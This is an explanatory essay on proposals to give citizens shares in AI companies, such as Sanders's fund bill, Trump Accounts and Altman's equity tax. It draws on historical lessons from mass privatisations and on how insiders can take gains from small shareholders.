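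A limit like that would prevent ruin, but it would also keep most people from buying enough shares to offset much of a wage loss. In the earlier example, a worker needed about $62,000 of AI shares to replace the wages she would lose in a boom. If she has $20,000 and the rules let her invest a tenth of it, her $2,000 stake would cover about 3% of the loss.

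## How could people without savings be given shares?

People without savings can own part of an AI company only if somebody gives them shares, so a limit on how much people may invest makes no difference to them. Politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways to give people shares, which differ in where the shares come from, who holds them, who votes them and what each citizen receives. As of early December 2026, none of the proposals aimed specifically at AI companies appears to have taken effect, though a federal programme gives some American children a small investment in index funds.

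### Donations from AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" for American citizens. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the initial money, the fund would invest across the AI economy, and citizens would receive the returns directly. OpenAI did not set a formula for the companies' contributions or decide who would control the fund. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses to them and had stopped taking new ones.

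*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government 5% of their equity. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. That is about $2,340 for each American, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would pay each person about $94 a year.

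Altman first took the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and by June 2026 the administration was discussing voluntary transfers of shares that might pay dividends to every American household. Industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but Fortune (2026) reports that the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them, unless it used a separate government-affiliated body. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion, and no company appears to have handed over shares since.

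Companies may have their own reasons to donate shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own failure to make a profit. Donating 5% of OpenAI, worth about $43 billion at its March valuation, might be worthwhile for the company because the government would then lose money if OpenAI failed. A donation may also be less than voluntary when the government is a large customer and can restrict the company's products.

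People usually cite the chip maker Intel as the precedent. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, mentions IBM as another company in which Trump has taken a stake. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants it had awarded Intel but not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. However, the deal gave citizens no accounts or dividends, so it is a precedent for government ownership, not for distributing shares.

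### Accounts in each person's name

Trump Accounts, which Congress created in its July 2025 tax law, give people shares of their own. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born between 2025 and 2028 whose parents sign up. Since July 2026, families and employers can add up to a combined $5,000 a year. The money must go into low-fee funds that track the S&P 500 or a similar index of American companies, and the fund's manager casts the shareholder votes. Children generally can't withdraw money before the year they turn 18.

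If the investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 every year, the account reaches roughly $143,000. So the accounts give every eligible child something, but most of the money in them may eventually belong to children whose parents could have invested anyway. The accounts also hold little AI stock, because an index fund's stake in a newly listed company such as Anthropic is very small.

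Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes letting such accounts hold stakes in AI companies. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would extend the accounts to young adults starting work and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or to move for a job. The framework mentions AI company equity as one way to fund the accounts, but doesn't specify who would supply the equity, how much each person would get or who would vote the shares.

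In one sentence of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls universal capital accounts "another vehicle" for supporting people if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In its framework, Anthropic proposes introducing them much earlier, while unemployment is still around 5%, because the investments need time to grow. The company concedes that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to only $1,276 in five years. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

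### Taxes that companies pay in shares

In a 2021 essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a more ambitious plan, the American Equity Fund. It would tax every company above a certain size 2.5% of its market value each year, payable in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment in both cash and shares, which Altman estimated at about $13,500 within a decade. The plan, which he discussed with the tax economist William Gale in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), never became law.

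After *t* years of this tax, a company's original shareholders own

(1 − 0.025)<sup>*t*</sup>

of what they started with. They keep 78% after 10 years and just under half after 28. But they would lose much of the value on the first day, because the price of a share reflects all the profits that the tax will later take. Take the earlier example of a share that pays a $1 dividend and costs $25. If its owner's part of the company shrinks by 2.5% every year, the same formula gives a price of

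1 / (0.03 + 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.025) ≈ $15.40

which is a fall of 38%. Altman assumed a fall of 15%.

Senator Bernie Sanders would take half of each large AI company's shares at once. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published in June 2026, covers any company with revenue of more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, AI models above a certain size, or robots that use AI. That threshold is low for an industry in which Anthropic took in as much in just over a day in the third quarter of 2026.

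The phrase "50% tax on the stock" could mean two things. A company with 100 shares might have to issue 50 new ones, which would give the government 50 out of 150, or a third. But the bill requires enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total after the tax. If there are *N* shares to begin with and *n* new ones, then

*n* / (*N* + *n*) = 1/2

so *n* = *N*, and the company has to double its shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a conservative think tank, reads the bill the same way. If the tax does not change the value of the company as a whole, the two readings affect the owners of a $1 trillion company as follows.

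| | Before the tax | 50 new shares | 100 new shares (the bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing owners | 100 of 100 shares | 100 of 150 (67%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Government fund | None | 50 of 150 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Value of the existing owners' shares | $1 trillion | $667 billion | $500 billion |

Whenever the company later issues a share, including as employee pay, it must also issue one to the fund. This keeps the fund's stake from being diluted, but it turns a one-time tax into a permanent tax on new shares. A company that pays too little owes enough extra shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

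Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so that the fund gets half of the AI business only. The AI company could then not belong to a company in any other line of business, which might force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic. Ninety days is very little time to separate Google's AI from its search engine. Before the bill came out, Sanders admitted in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that it is "complicated" for the government to own much of a company that does AI alongside other things.

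Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Who would vote the government's shares

Sanders's fund would belong to the Treasury, but a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage it. The president would appoint the commissioners for five years, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Courts have weakened this protection for other agencies in recent years. Four commissioners would come from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan names provided by Congress". No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the minority party's leaders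 would submit no lists.

The commission would vote all the fund's shares and choose people to represent it on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other owners. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

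Sanders wrote that the government would have "equal representation" on each board, but it might get more. Under the bill, the commission would have to elect as many directors as its votes allow. Many small shareholders never vote, so a single owner with half of all the votes would usually have a majority of those cast, and in most companies a majority can elect every director.

Transferring shares to the fund is harder at companies with special voting shares. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so if founders own a class with 10 votes a share, the fund would get as many of those shares as they have. But at Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A second identical share for the government could not also carry 50.1%, and the bill has no rule for this case.

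### Where the payments would come from

The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus the cost of running the fund. Congress could send the money to citizens or spend it on health care, education or housing. Nobody would have a legal right to the $1,000 a year that Sanders advertises, because Congress would have to approve the spending.

It is also unclear how the fund would get the cash. Under the bill, payments to the public can't force the fund to sell its shares, so it would mainly depend on dividends. To receive $350 billion, or 5% of its estimated value, the fund would need the companies to pay out $700 billion, since private owners would hold the other half of the shares. That is nearly as much as the five largest cloud companies are forecast to invest in 2026. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70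 billion, or about $205 for each American. The commission could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. It could also sell shares, but the fund would then gradually give up its half of the votes.

Existing shareholders would pay for the $7 trillion fund. Among Americans, the richest tenth of households would bear most of the cost, but ordinary savers would bear some of it. Someone with $50,000 in an index fund, a fifth of it in AI companies, would lose $5,000 if those shares lost half their value. With payments of $1,000 a year, she would take five years to recover the loss, while someone with no savings would gain from the first payment.

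### Would investors stay?

American Action Forum argues that the tax would weaken innovation. The rule on later share issues would make new investments less profitable, although a surprise tax on existing shares would not by itself do so if investors believed it would never happen again. Suppose a company sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Private investors provide all the money, but the fund receives half of whatever the data centre adds to the company's value. For the private owners to break even, the data centre has to be worth at least $40 billion.

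Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, because the fund then bears half the cost and gets half the gain. But young AI companies have little or no profit and have relied heavily on selling shares. Anthropic raised over $80 billion that way in its IPO alone. A start-up's first investors would also expect to lose half of the company once it grew large enough for the tax. Sanders could remove the first problem by having the fund pay for its half of new shares, though the fund would need a lot of cash.

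Some investment would continue even under a tax like this, since a company that expects to capture much of the world's income can lose half of it and still be extremely profitable. Slower investment is also part of what Sanders wants. He said in his press release that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". People who think AI companies are moving dangerously fast may see lower investment as a benefit, but they should also expect lower payments to citizens.

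Critics also expect companies to leave. The Center Square quotes analysts who think the bill would send AI work abroad and put American companies at a disadvantage. The bill covers the simplest case, in which an American AI company moves its legal home abroad. The US would generally still tax the company if its old shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers stay in the US along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies that do substantial business in their new home country are exempt.

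These rules would make it hard for Anthropic or OpenAI to move abroad only on paper. They would do less to stop founders from starting new AI companies abroad. The bill does not limit the tax to American companies, but the US has little power to make a foreign company issue shares, short of shutting it out of the American market. So I would worry more about new companies than existing ones.

### Can a government own AI companies and regulate them?

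Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, argues that the federal government cannot remain neutral if it owns AI companies that it already buys from, taxes and investigates. Some critics who share Sanders's aims agree. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that if adding another $5 trillion to Nvidia's value doubled the value of the fund's Nvidia shares, the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The essay cites Norway's stakes in oil companies as an earlier case.

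The conflict exists to some extent without the fund, because the corporate income tax already gives the federal government 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. If the government also owned half of what was left, its share would rise to about 60 cents. Strict safety rules that cost the companies money would then cost the government almost three times as much as they do now.

Defenders see ownership as a way to influence companies from the inside. The tax scholars whose proposal Sanders adopted write for the LPE Project that it would give the public a voice in the largest AI companies as well as revenue. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends". The bill partly answers the critics, since the commission has to pursue public safety and need only keep the companies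 solvent. It also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress decides how to spend the payments, and voters would complain to its members if safety rules made the payments smaller.

American Action Forum also objects that one agency would have representatives on the boards of competing companies. The bill bans the commission from coordinating how rivals compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same goals. A regulator could require safety tests without sitting on any boards, so the case for government votes depends on whether directors would learn about problems that a regulator would miss. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid many of these problems and pay citizens just as much, though it could not push for dividends.

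### An account or a fund?

| Plan | Where the shares come from | Who holds them | What a citizen receives | Who votes | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Partly from AI companies | A national fund | A share of the returns | Undecided | Proposal |
| Trump administration's talks | Donations, perhaps 1% to 5% of each company | The government or a linked body | Possibly a dividend | Undecided | No known deal |
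| Government stake in Intel | New shares, paid for with promised grants | The government | Nothing directly | The government, mostly with Intel's board | In place |
| Trump Accounts | Bought on the market | The child | An index fund | Fund managers | Operating |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Partly from AI companies, terms undecided | Each person | An investment account | Undecided | Proposal |
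| Altman's American Equity Fund | An annual 2.5% tax | A fund, then adult citizens | Shares and cash every year | Undecided | 2021 essay |
| Sanders's fund | New shares equal to all existing ones | The Treasury | Cash or services, if Congress approves | A commission | Bill not passed |

The person named on an account owns it, so she can see what it is worth, leave it to her children, and sue if somebody takes it. She can also sell the shares when she needs money, but she then loses any later gains, and past giveaways suggest that many people sell early. Anthropic's plan would encourage some early selling by allowing withdrawals for retraining. Altman wanted citizens to be free to spend each payment, but proposed that courts refuse to enforce contracts to sell or borrow against future payments.

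A public fund prevents people from selling their shares, and it can include children who are not yet born. A one-time grant of accounts leaves those children out unless the government keeps paying for new ones. But a fund's payments depend on its managers and on politicians. Sanders's bill cites Alaska in its findings, where the state's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 payment included one-off help with energy costs. The payments fell largely because Alaska's legislature decides each year how much of the money to pay out and how much to spend on the state budget, not because the fund lost a similar share of its value.

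DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska also filled their funds with revenue from resources they already controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from a public resource too, humanity's accumulated knowledge. That may justify some public claim, but it does not explain why the claim should be half.

Altman's plan combines some strengths of both designs. A fund collects shares and distributes new ones every year, so people who sell this year's shares still receive next year's, and later generations are included. However, a future government could repeal an annual tax more easily than it could take back shares that people already own. For someone who doesn't know when she might lose her wages, a permanent stream of payments seems more useful than a single account she could empty too soon. The account is better if she has more reason to distrust politicians than her own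 judgement.

### What about everyone outside the United States?

All these plans serve Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's people. Sanders's argument does not support this limit. If the public deserves half of the AI companies because they trained their models on the "collective knowledge of humanity", then a novelist in Lagos whose books were in the training data has as good a claim as an American novelist. Foreigners who own shares in the companies would lose half their stake and receive none of the payments. Other governments could copy the tax, but most have no large AI company to apply it to.

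Anthropic writes that the principles behind its framework are "intended to be global", but the accounts it proposes are for Americans. Few plans cover the whole world. HackerNoon's *Re* mentions a global equity trust that the American entrepreneur Peter Barnes described in a talk at Google in 2007. Forethought's plan for an international project, discussed earlier, would reserve a tenth of the equity for cooperating states.

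The most developed proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. An AI company that signed it would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, but would not transfer any shares. In the paper's illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

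With world output at $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. If it earned $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, it would owe 1% of the next $1.08 trillion and 20% of the last $1.2 trillion. That comes to about $251 billion, or $31 for each person in the world. It would pay far more if its profits reached a tenth of world output. The promise is cheap to make now because nobody knows which company will earn such large profits, and almost all of the cost falls in futures where that company's shareholders are already enormously rich.

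No major AI company is known to have signed the clause, but the idea has continued in other forms. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, follows both national and global plans, and its piece *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises Anthropic's framework. Charities also own parts of some AI companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the business, and Anthropic plans the Public Benefit Fund described earlier. Such charities can spend money anywhere in the world, but their directors choose the projects. A person in Lagos, for example, owns no share that she can sell and has no right to a payment.

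## Do widely distributed shares stay widely distributed?

Governments have handed out shares to whole populations, usually while privatising state companies. In most of these programmes, ownership or control became concentrated again within a few years, sometimes even when people kept their shares.

### Why people sell early

Russia ran the largest programme. From October 1992, about 150 million Russians could each buy a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for 25 roubles, or about five US cents. In *Privatizing Russia* (1993), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised on the programme, report that people had picked up almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. Voucher holders could bid for shares in state companies at auction, hand the voucher to an investment fund or sell it for cash.

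In a poll taken near the end of Russia's voucher privatization programme in 1994, 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers, 12% had given them away and another 12% had done nothing with them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*.

People who sold their vouchers early got a poor price. A voucher usually cost less than $10 in the first half of 1993, but more than $20 by early November. The shares it could buy were cheap too. Boycko and colleagues calculated that, at auction prices, the whole of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. At those prices, ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a lot of land in Moscow, was worth about $16 million.

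Selling can still make sense for a poor person. A family that can borrow only at 50% a year is better off selling a share growing 15% a year than keeping it and borrowing. Richer people need the cash less urgently, so shares tend to pass to them even if everyone knows equally well what the shares are worth.

Mongolia tried to share a single asset, the Tavan Tolgoi coal deposit. In 2011, it reserved 10% of the shares in the mining company for citizens ahead of a planned international IPO. The Moscow Times (2011) estimated that each person's shares could be worth about $300. The government later raised the citizens' planned stake to 20%, and in April 2012 parliament granted every citizen 1,072 shares. According to gogo.mn's *Earnings per Share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi Stands at MNT 48*, the grant covered 14.75% of the company, with shares valued at 933 tugrik each, or about 1 million tugrik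 per person.

Uncertain markets delayed the IPO, so citizens had no public market to sell on. Shortly before a parliamentary election, the government offered to buy their shares for 1 million tugrik, then about $800, Tokyo Weekender reported. More than a million Mongolians expected to sell, according to assa.mn, including a retired teacher who wanted to build a wooden house.

The teacher's choice looks reasonable in hindsight. The company ran at a loss until 2017. From its 2024 profit, it allocated 285,000 tugrik to each citizen with 1,072 shares, according to the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025). E-Mongolia Academy's *The survey on how to receive the remaining dividend* (2025) gives the amount as 350,000. Either amount is a good annual return on 1 million tugrik, but the currency had lost more than half its value against the dollar since 2012, so the payment was worth only about $80 to $100.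 gogo.mn (2025) reported that of the first 256,000 people to state a preference, 243,000 wanted cash and 12,000 chose a savings fund.

Britain sold shares in its state companies instead of giving them away, but it set low prices and favoured small investors. More than two million people bought shares in British Telecom in 1984. They paid a first instalment of 50p on a price of 130p. The part-paid shares closed at 93p on the first day, so buyers could nearly double their money by selling immediately. To discourage this, the government offered bonus shares to people who kept their shares for three years.

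The number of British shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million in the early 1990s, though over half of them owned shares in only one company. Many other buyers soon sold their shares. British Aerospace had about 158,000 shareholders after the government first sold shares in it in 1981, and fewer than 30,000 a few years later. Individuals owned 28% of the stock market by value in 1981, 20% in 1990 and 11% in 2022. The main reason for this decline was the growth of pension funds and, later, foreign investors. Privatisation was far too small to reverse the decline, though it did not cause it.

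### How insiders and funds gained control

Russians who used their vouchers to buy shares rarely gained any influence over the companies. Before the auctions, workers and managers at 78% of companies chose to buy 51% of the voting shares for 1.7 times the assets' July 1992 book value, a price that inflation had made very low. The average auction then offered outsiders only about 22% of the shares.

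Managers also knew much more than the public about what their companies were worth. The managers of one hotel in central Moscow tried to keep the auction price down by disguising the company's name, presumably so that they could buy more shares themselves. The trick failed, but even when citizens knew a company's correct name, few could have judged the value of a tractor factory or a fishing fleet.

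Pooling vouchers in funds did not solve the problem. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, about 500 Russian funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of privatised companies. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of these funds and found that they had little influence over companies that insiders controlled. Some unlicensed funds disappeared with people's vouchers.

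Vouchers were not the main source of the greatest Russian fortunes. In 1995, after the voucher programme had ended, the government pledged large stakes in oil and metals companies to banks as security for loans that it never repaid. The banks then sold the stakes, often at low prices to themselves or their associates. Even a well-designed voucher programme would not have given citizens a share of assets the government had kept out of it.

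In Czechoslovakia, and later the Czech Republic, investment funds rather than company insiders took control of privatised companies. Each adult could buy 1,000 investment points for about $35 and use them to bid for shares. About 8 million of the 10.4 million Czechs took part. Most gave their points to funds, some of which advertised spectacular returns. The Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university, promised people at least ten times what they had paid for their points. A Czech court later convicted the funds' founder, Viktor Kožený, of fraud.

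*Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) reports that funds received 72% of the points in the first round of privatisation and 63.5% in the second. In the first round, ten management companies controlled 67% of the funds' points, or almost half of all the points in the country. By 1996, about 15 funds owned two thirds of the shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up*.

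This concentration did not depend on small owners selling. In a survey of about 1,300 Czech participants, 53% had not sold any of their shares. Most people had already given up control when they handed their points to the funds, whose managers cast the votes.

The rules also gave managers little reason to improve the companies. Funds under the same management could own at most 20% of a company, and a manager could charge an annual fee of 2% of a fund's value. Suppose a manager's work adds 100 million crowns to the value of a company. His funds gain at most 20 million, so his annual fee rises by at most 400,000 crowns. If he instead makes the company sell goods worth 10 million to his own business for 5 million, he gains 5 million at once. The funds' investors bear up to a fifth of the loss, and the company's other owners bear the rest.

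Czechs called this sort of transfer "tunnelling". Šuterová argues that it was less common than people believe. She compared the returns of 149 funds with the Prague share index and found that most did about as well as the market. But the index measured the same companies that the funds owned, so if managers stripped those companies of assets, the index would fall along with the funds and her comparison would not reveal it. She also had no data for funds that never traded, and authorities had identified fraud at 27 of the 149 she studied, almost one in five. Pistor and Spicer, in *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization and Beyond*, found that most voucher funds in both countries failed to become viable investment businesses.

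Estonia tried a different approach for some of its more promising companies, first selling a controlling stake to a large investor and then letting citizens use vouchers to buy the remaining shares. The sale concentrated control from the start, but evaluators at the World Bank thought the approach gave small shareholders a better chance of owning shares that kept their value.

### Alaska's shares and its pooled fund

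Alaska Native corporations are an example of widely distributed shares that people cannot sell. In 1971, Congress settled indigenous land claims in Alaska by transferring 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations. Nearly 80,000 Alaska Natives became shareholders, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation. Congress banned sales for 20 years and, before the ban expired, extended it indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Shareholders can still leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives.

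The ban has largely kept ownership with Alaska Natives and their descendants for over half a century, but it also meant that shareholders could not sell their shares when their corporations did badly. The economist Steve Colt calculated that the regional corporations lost about 80% of their original cash in business operations between 1973 and 1993. Several later became large and profitable. Regional corporations must share 70% of their timber and mineral income with one another, which gives shareholders some diversification, since not every region has oil or forests.

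Children born after 18 December 1971 received no shares under the original rules and had to wait to inherit them. Corporations can now issue shares to younger people if existing shareholders agree, and several have. But the new shares dilute the existing shareholders' stakes.

The Alaska Permanent Fund, the state oil fund that Sanders's bill cites, includes new generations automatically. The state constitution has reserved at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties for the fund since 1976. Since 1982, the state has paid an equal annual dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. Residents have no shares to sell, so someone who spends all of this year's dividend still receives next year's. Residents also can't leave their claim to their children, and they lose it if they move away.

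The main drawback of this arrangement is that the legislature and the governor both have power over the payments. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it to $1,022 per person. The state supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

### Why equal stakes grow apart

Even if nobody sells, equal stakes become unequal when some people earn higher returns. Suppose two people each receive $20,000 of shares and reinvest everything they earn. After 30 years at 15% and 10% a year respectively, they have

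$20,000 × 1.15<sup>30</sup> ≈ $1,324,000

$20,000 × 1.10<sup>30</sup> ≈ $349,000

If two people start with equal shareholdings and reinvest all their returns, but one earns 15% a year and the other 10%, the first has almost four times as much after 30 years and about 14 times as much after 60. Different saving rates have a similar effect. If both earn 10% but one spends half of that return each year, the other has about four times as much after 30 years.

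In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that transformative AI would make such differences much more important. At present, machines need workers, so as rich people save and build more machines, each additional machine adds less to production and workers become more valuable. An extra hammer, for example, is of little use without someone to hold it. Returns on capital fall and wages rise, which has tended to limit the inequality that accumulating capital creates.

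If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, this correction disappears. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so income becomes about as unequal as wealth. Assuming everyone owned the same mix of assets, that would raise the US Gini coefficient of income before redistribution from 0.42 to about 0.75. The real figure could be higher because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain less from automation than company shares.

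Inequality would stabilise if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. But Trammell and Patel expect rich people to keep saving a larger fraction, as they have in the past, and to earn higher returns because many fast-growing companies accept only large investors. In the US, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. Today, entrepreneurs who start with little money create new fortunes that compete with old ones, but this would stop if AI systems owned by existing investors did the entrepreneurs' work.

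Trammell and Patel start from today's unequal ownership. An equal grant would give everyone a better starting position, but the same forces would then make holdings unequal again, both among the public and between the public and the founders. Suppose all AI shares earn 15% a year, and the public owns 10% of them through a fund that pays out a third of its return for people to live on. The fund grows by 10% a year, while the other owners reinvest everything and their holdings grow by 15%. After 30 years, the public's part of the total has fallen from 10% to less than 3%, although nobody has sold the fund or stolen from it.

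### Would wages and democracy limit the divergence?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines have to replace workers perfectly in every task, or building more machines has to stay profitable however many already exist. The second condition is hard to meet if AI equipment quickly becomes obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, every additional machine has to earn more than 33% a year. Once new machines earn less than that, people stop adding more, and workers keep part of the income.

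This is a good objection to the claim that capital will eventually receive everything. It is less reassuring for people who live on wages, because Albrecht accepts that capital's share could reach 60%, 70% or even 80%. A household without shares would still fall far behind, though wages would soften the effect of poor investments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that the argument assumes humans will still own the capital and property rights will last. If democratic governments stay in control, he expects voters to demand massive redistribution before inequality becomes extreme. He also doubts that inequality is a problem in itself if everyone is rich. In the first example above, the person with the lower return still ends up with 17 times her original stake. But he takes seriously the worry that very rich people can turn their money into political power, even if everyone gets richer.

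The decline in the public's combined stake may therefore matter much more than the gap between two ordinary shareholders. A person with $349,000 instead of $1.3 million can still live reasonably well. But if the public as a whole owns only 3% of the economy's most important companies, it has little say in how they are run, and a law that took away that 3% would cost the other owners nothing.

### What the remedies cost shareholders

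A ban on sales is the most direct way to stop poor people from losing their shares. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho discuss three reasons for giving people capital instead of cash they can spend freely. People may save too little, the state may be able to invest more cheaply than individuals, and concentrated control of capital may harm everyone else. The third reason could justify restrictions even on people who know what they are doing, because each sale gives the buyer a little more power.

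Under a strict ban on selling, someone with $20,000 in shares that pay a 1% dividend would get only $200 a year and could not sell the shares if she lost her job. The ban would also have to cover loans against the shares and contracts that promise a buyer all future gains, or people could use them to sell in practice. If she must keep shares in one company, she also bears the risk that it fails. A better rule would let her exchange those shares for others inside a locked account but not withdraw the money.

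Staged release restricts people less. If they can sell only a tenth of their shares each year, they can't sell them all in the first few months, when they know least about what the shares are worth. This might have helped Russians who sold their vouchers for less than $10. But someone who sells each tenth as it becomes available has no shares left after ten years, so staged release mostly delays concentration.

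A pooled fund spreads the risk and may be able to invest in private companies, but its members can't sell when they need money and its managers control the votes. The Czech experience suggests that such a fund needs strict limits on deals between its managers and the companies it owns. Most of the changes Šuterová found in Czech funds' pricing came in 1998, when the law became stricter. After that, most funds' prices were less volatile and investors seemed to trust the funds more.

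Besides reaching later generations, repeated grants like those in Altman's plan can stop initially equal stakes from becoming ever more unequal. Suppose half the population earns 15% a year and the other half 10%, and the government takes 2.5% of everyone's capital each year and redistributes it equally. If people keep the shares they receive, the slower half's portion of all capital settles at about 21% instead of falling towards zero. The faster half is then almost four times as rich, and that ratio stays constant. The drawback is that careful savers give up part of their capital every year, some of it to people who sell whatever they receive.

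A grant like this is also a tax on capital, and Trammell and Patel want such a tax to be highly progressive and worldwide. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment for every newborn. They accept that taxing capital would reduce saving and slow growth, and that owners would move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Faster growth lets owners shift their capital sooner. If an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

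People can respond even to a worldwide tax by saving less. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 20% tax on investment income means projects must earn 5% before tax. Albrecht argues that companies would then build fewer machines and workers' wages would fall. The loss could be large while most people still depend on wages, though the government could use the revenue to compensate them. Once few people earn wages, the tax can do less of this damage, but by then owners may find it much easier to move their capital where it can't be taxed.

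## What protects small shareholders from those who control the company?

People who never sell their shares can still lose their part of the gains to whoever runs the company. Some Czech fund managers took money from other owners by making companies trade with the managers' own businesses at prices that were bad for the companies. Small owners of AI companies face similar risks, even if no government interferes with their shares.

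### How insiders can take the gains

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and has a billion shares, so each is worth $100. Its founders own 20% of the shares and control the board. If the board gives them 250 million new shares for nothing, the company is still worth $100 billion, but each share is now worth $80. The other shareholders lose $16 billion and the founders gain it.

Founders who also own a data centre business can get money out less visibly. If the company pays that business $3 billion for computing worth $2 billion, the founders gain $1 billion as its owners and lose only $200 million as shareholders. They could also make the company license its best AI model cheaply to another firm of theirs. In general, controllers who own a fraction *e* of a company and divert *D* dollars to themselves gain

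(1 − *e*) × *D*

so the temptation grows as their own stake shrinks.

Controllers can also keep the profits inside the company for decades and pay themselves well to manage it. Small shareholders then get money only by selling their shares, perhaps to the controllers. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and the founders know that an unreleased model will raise their value to $300. Small shareholders might accept an offer of $130 because it is well above the market price, and they would lose $170 a share by doing so. AI companies often test models internally before the public learns what the models can do, so their insiders may have unusually good opportunities to buy shares for less than they are worth.

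### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five share classes. Two carry a claim on profits, and the other three exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as class A | None, except where the law requires them |
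| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

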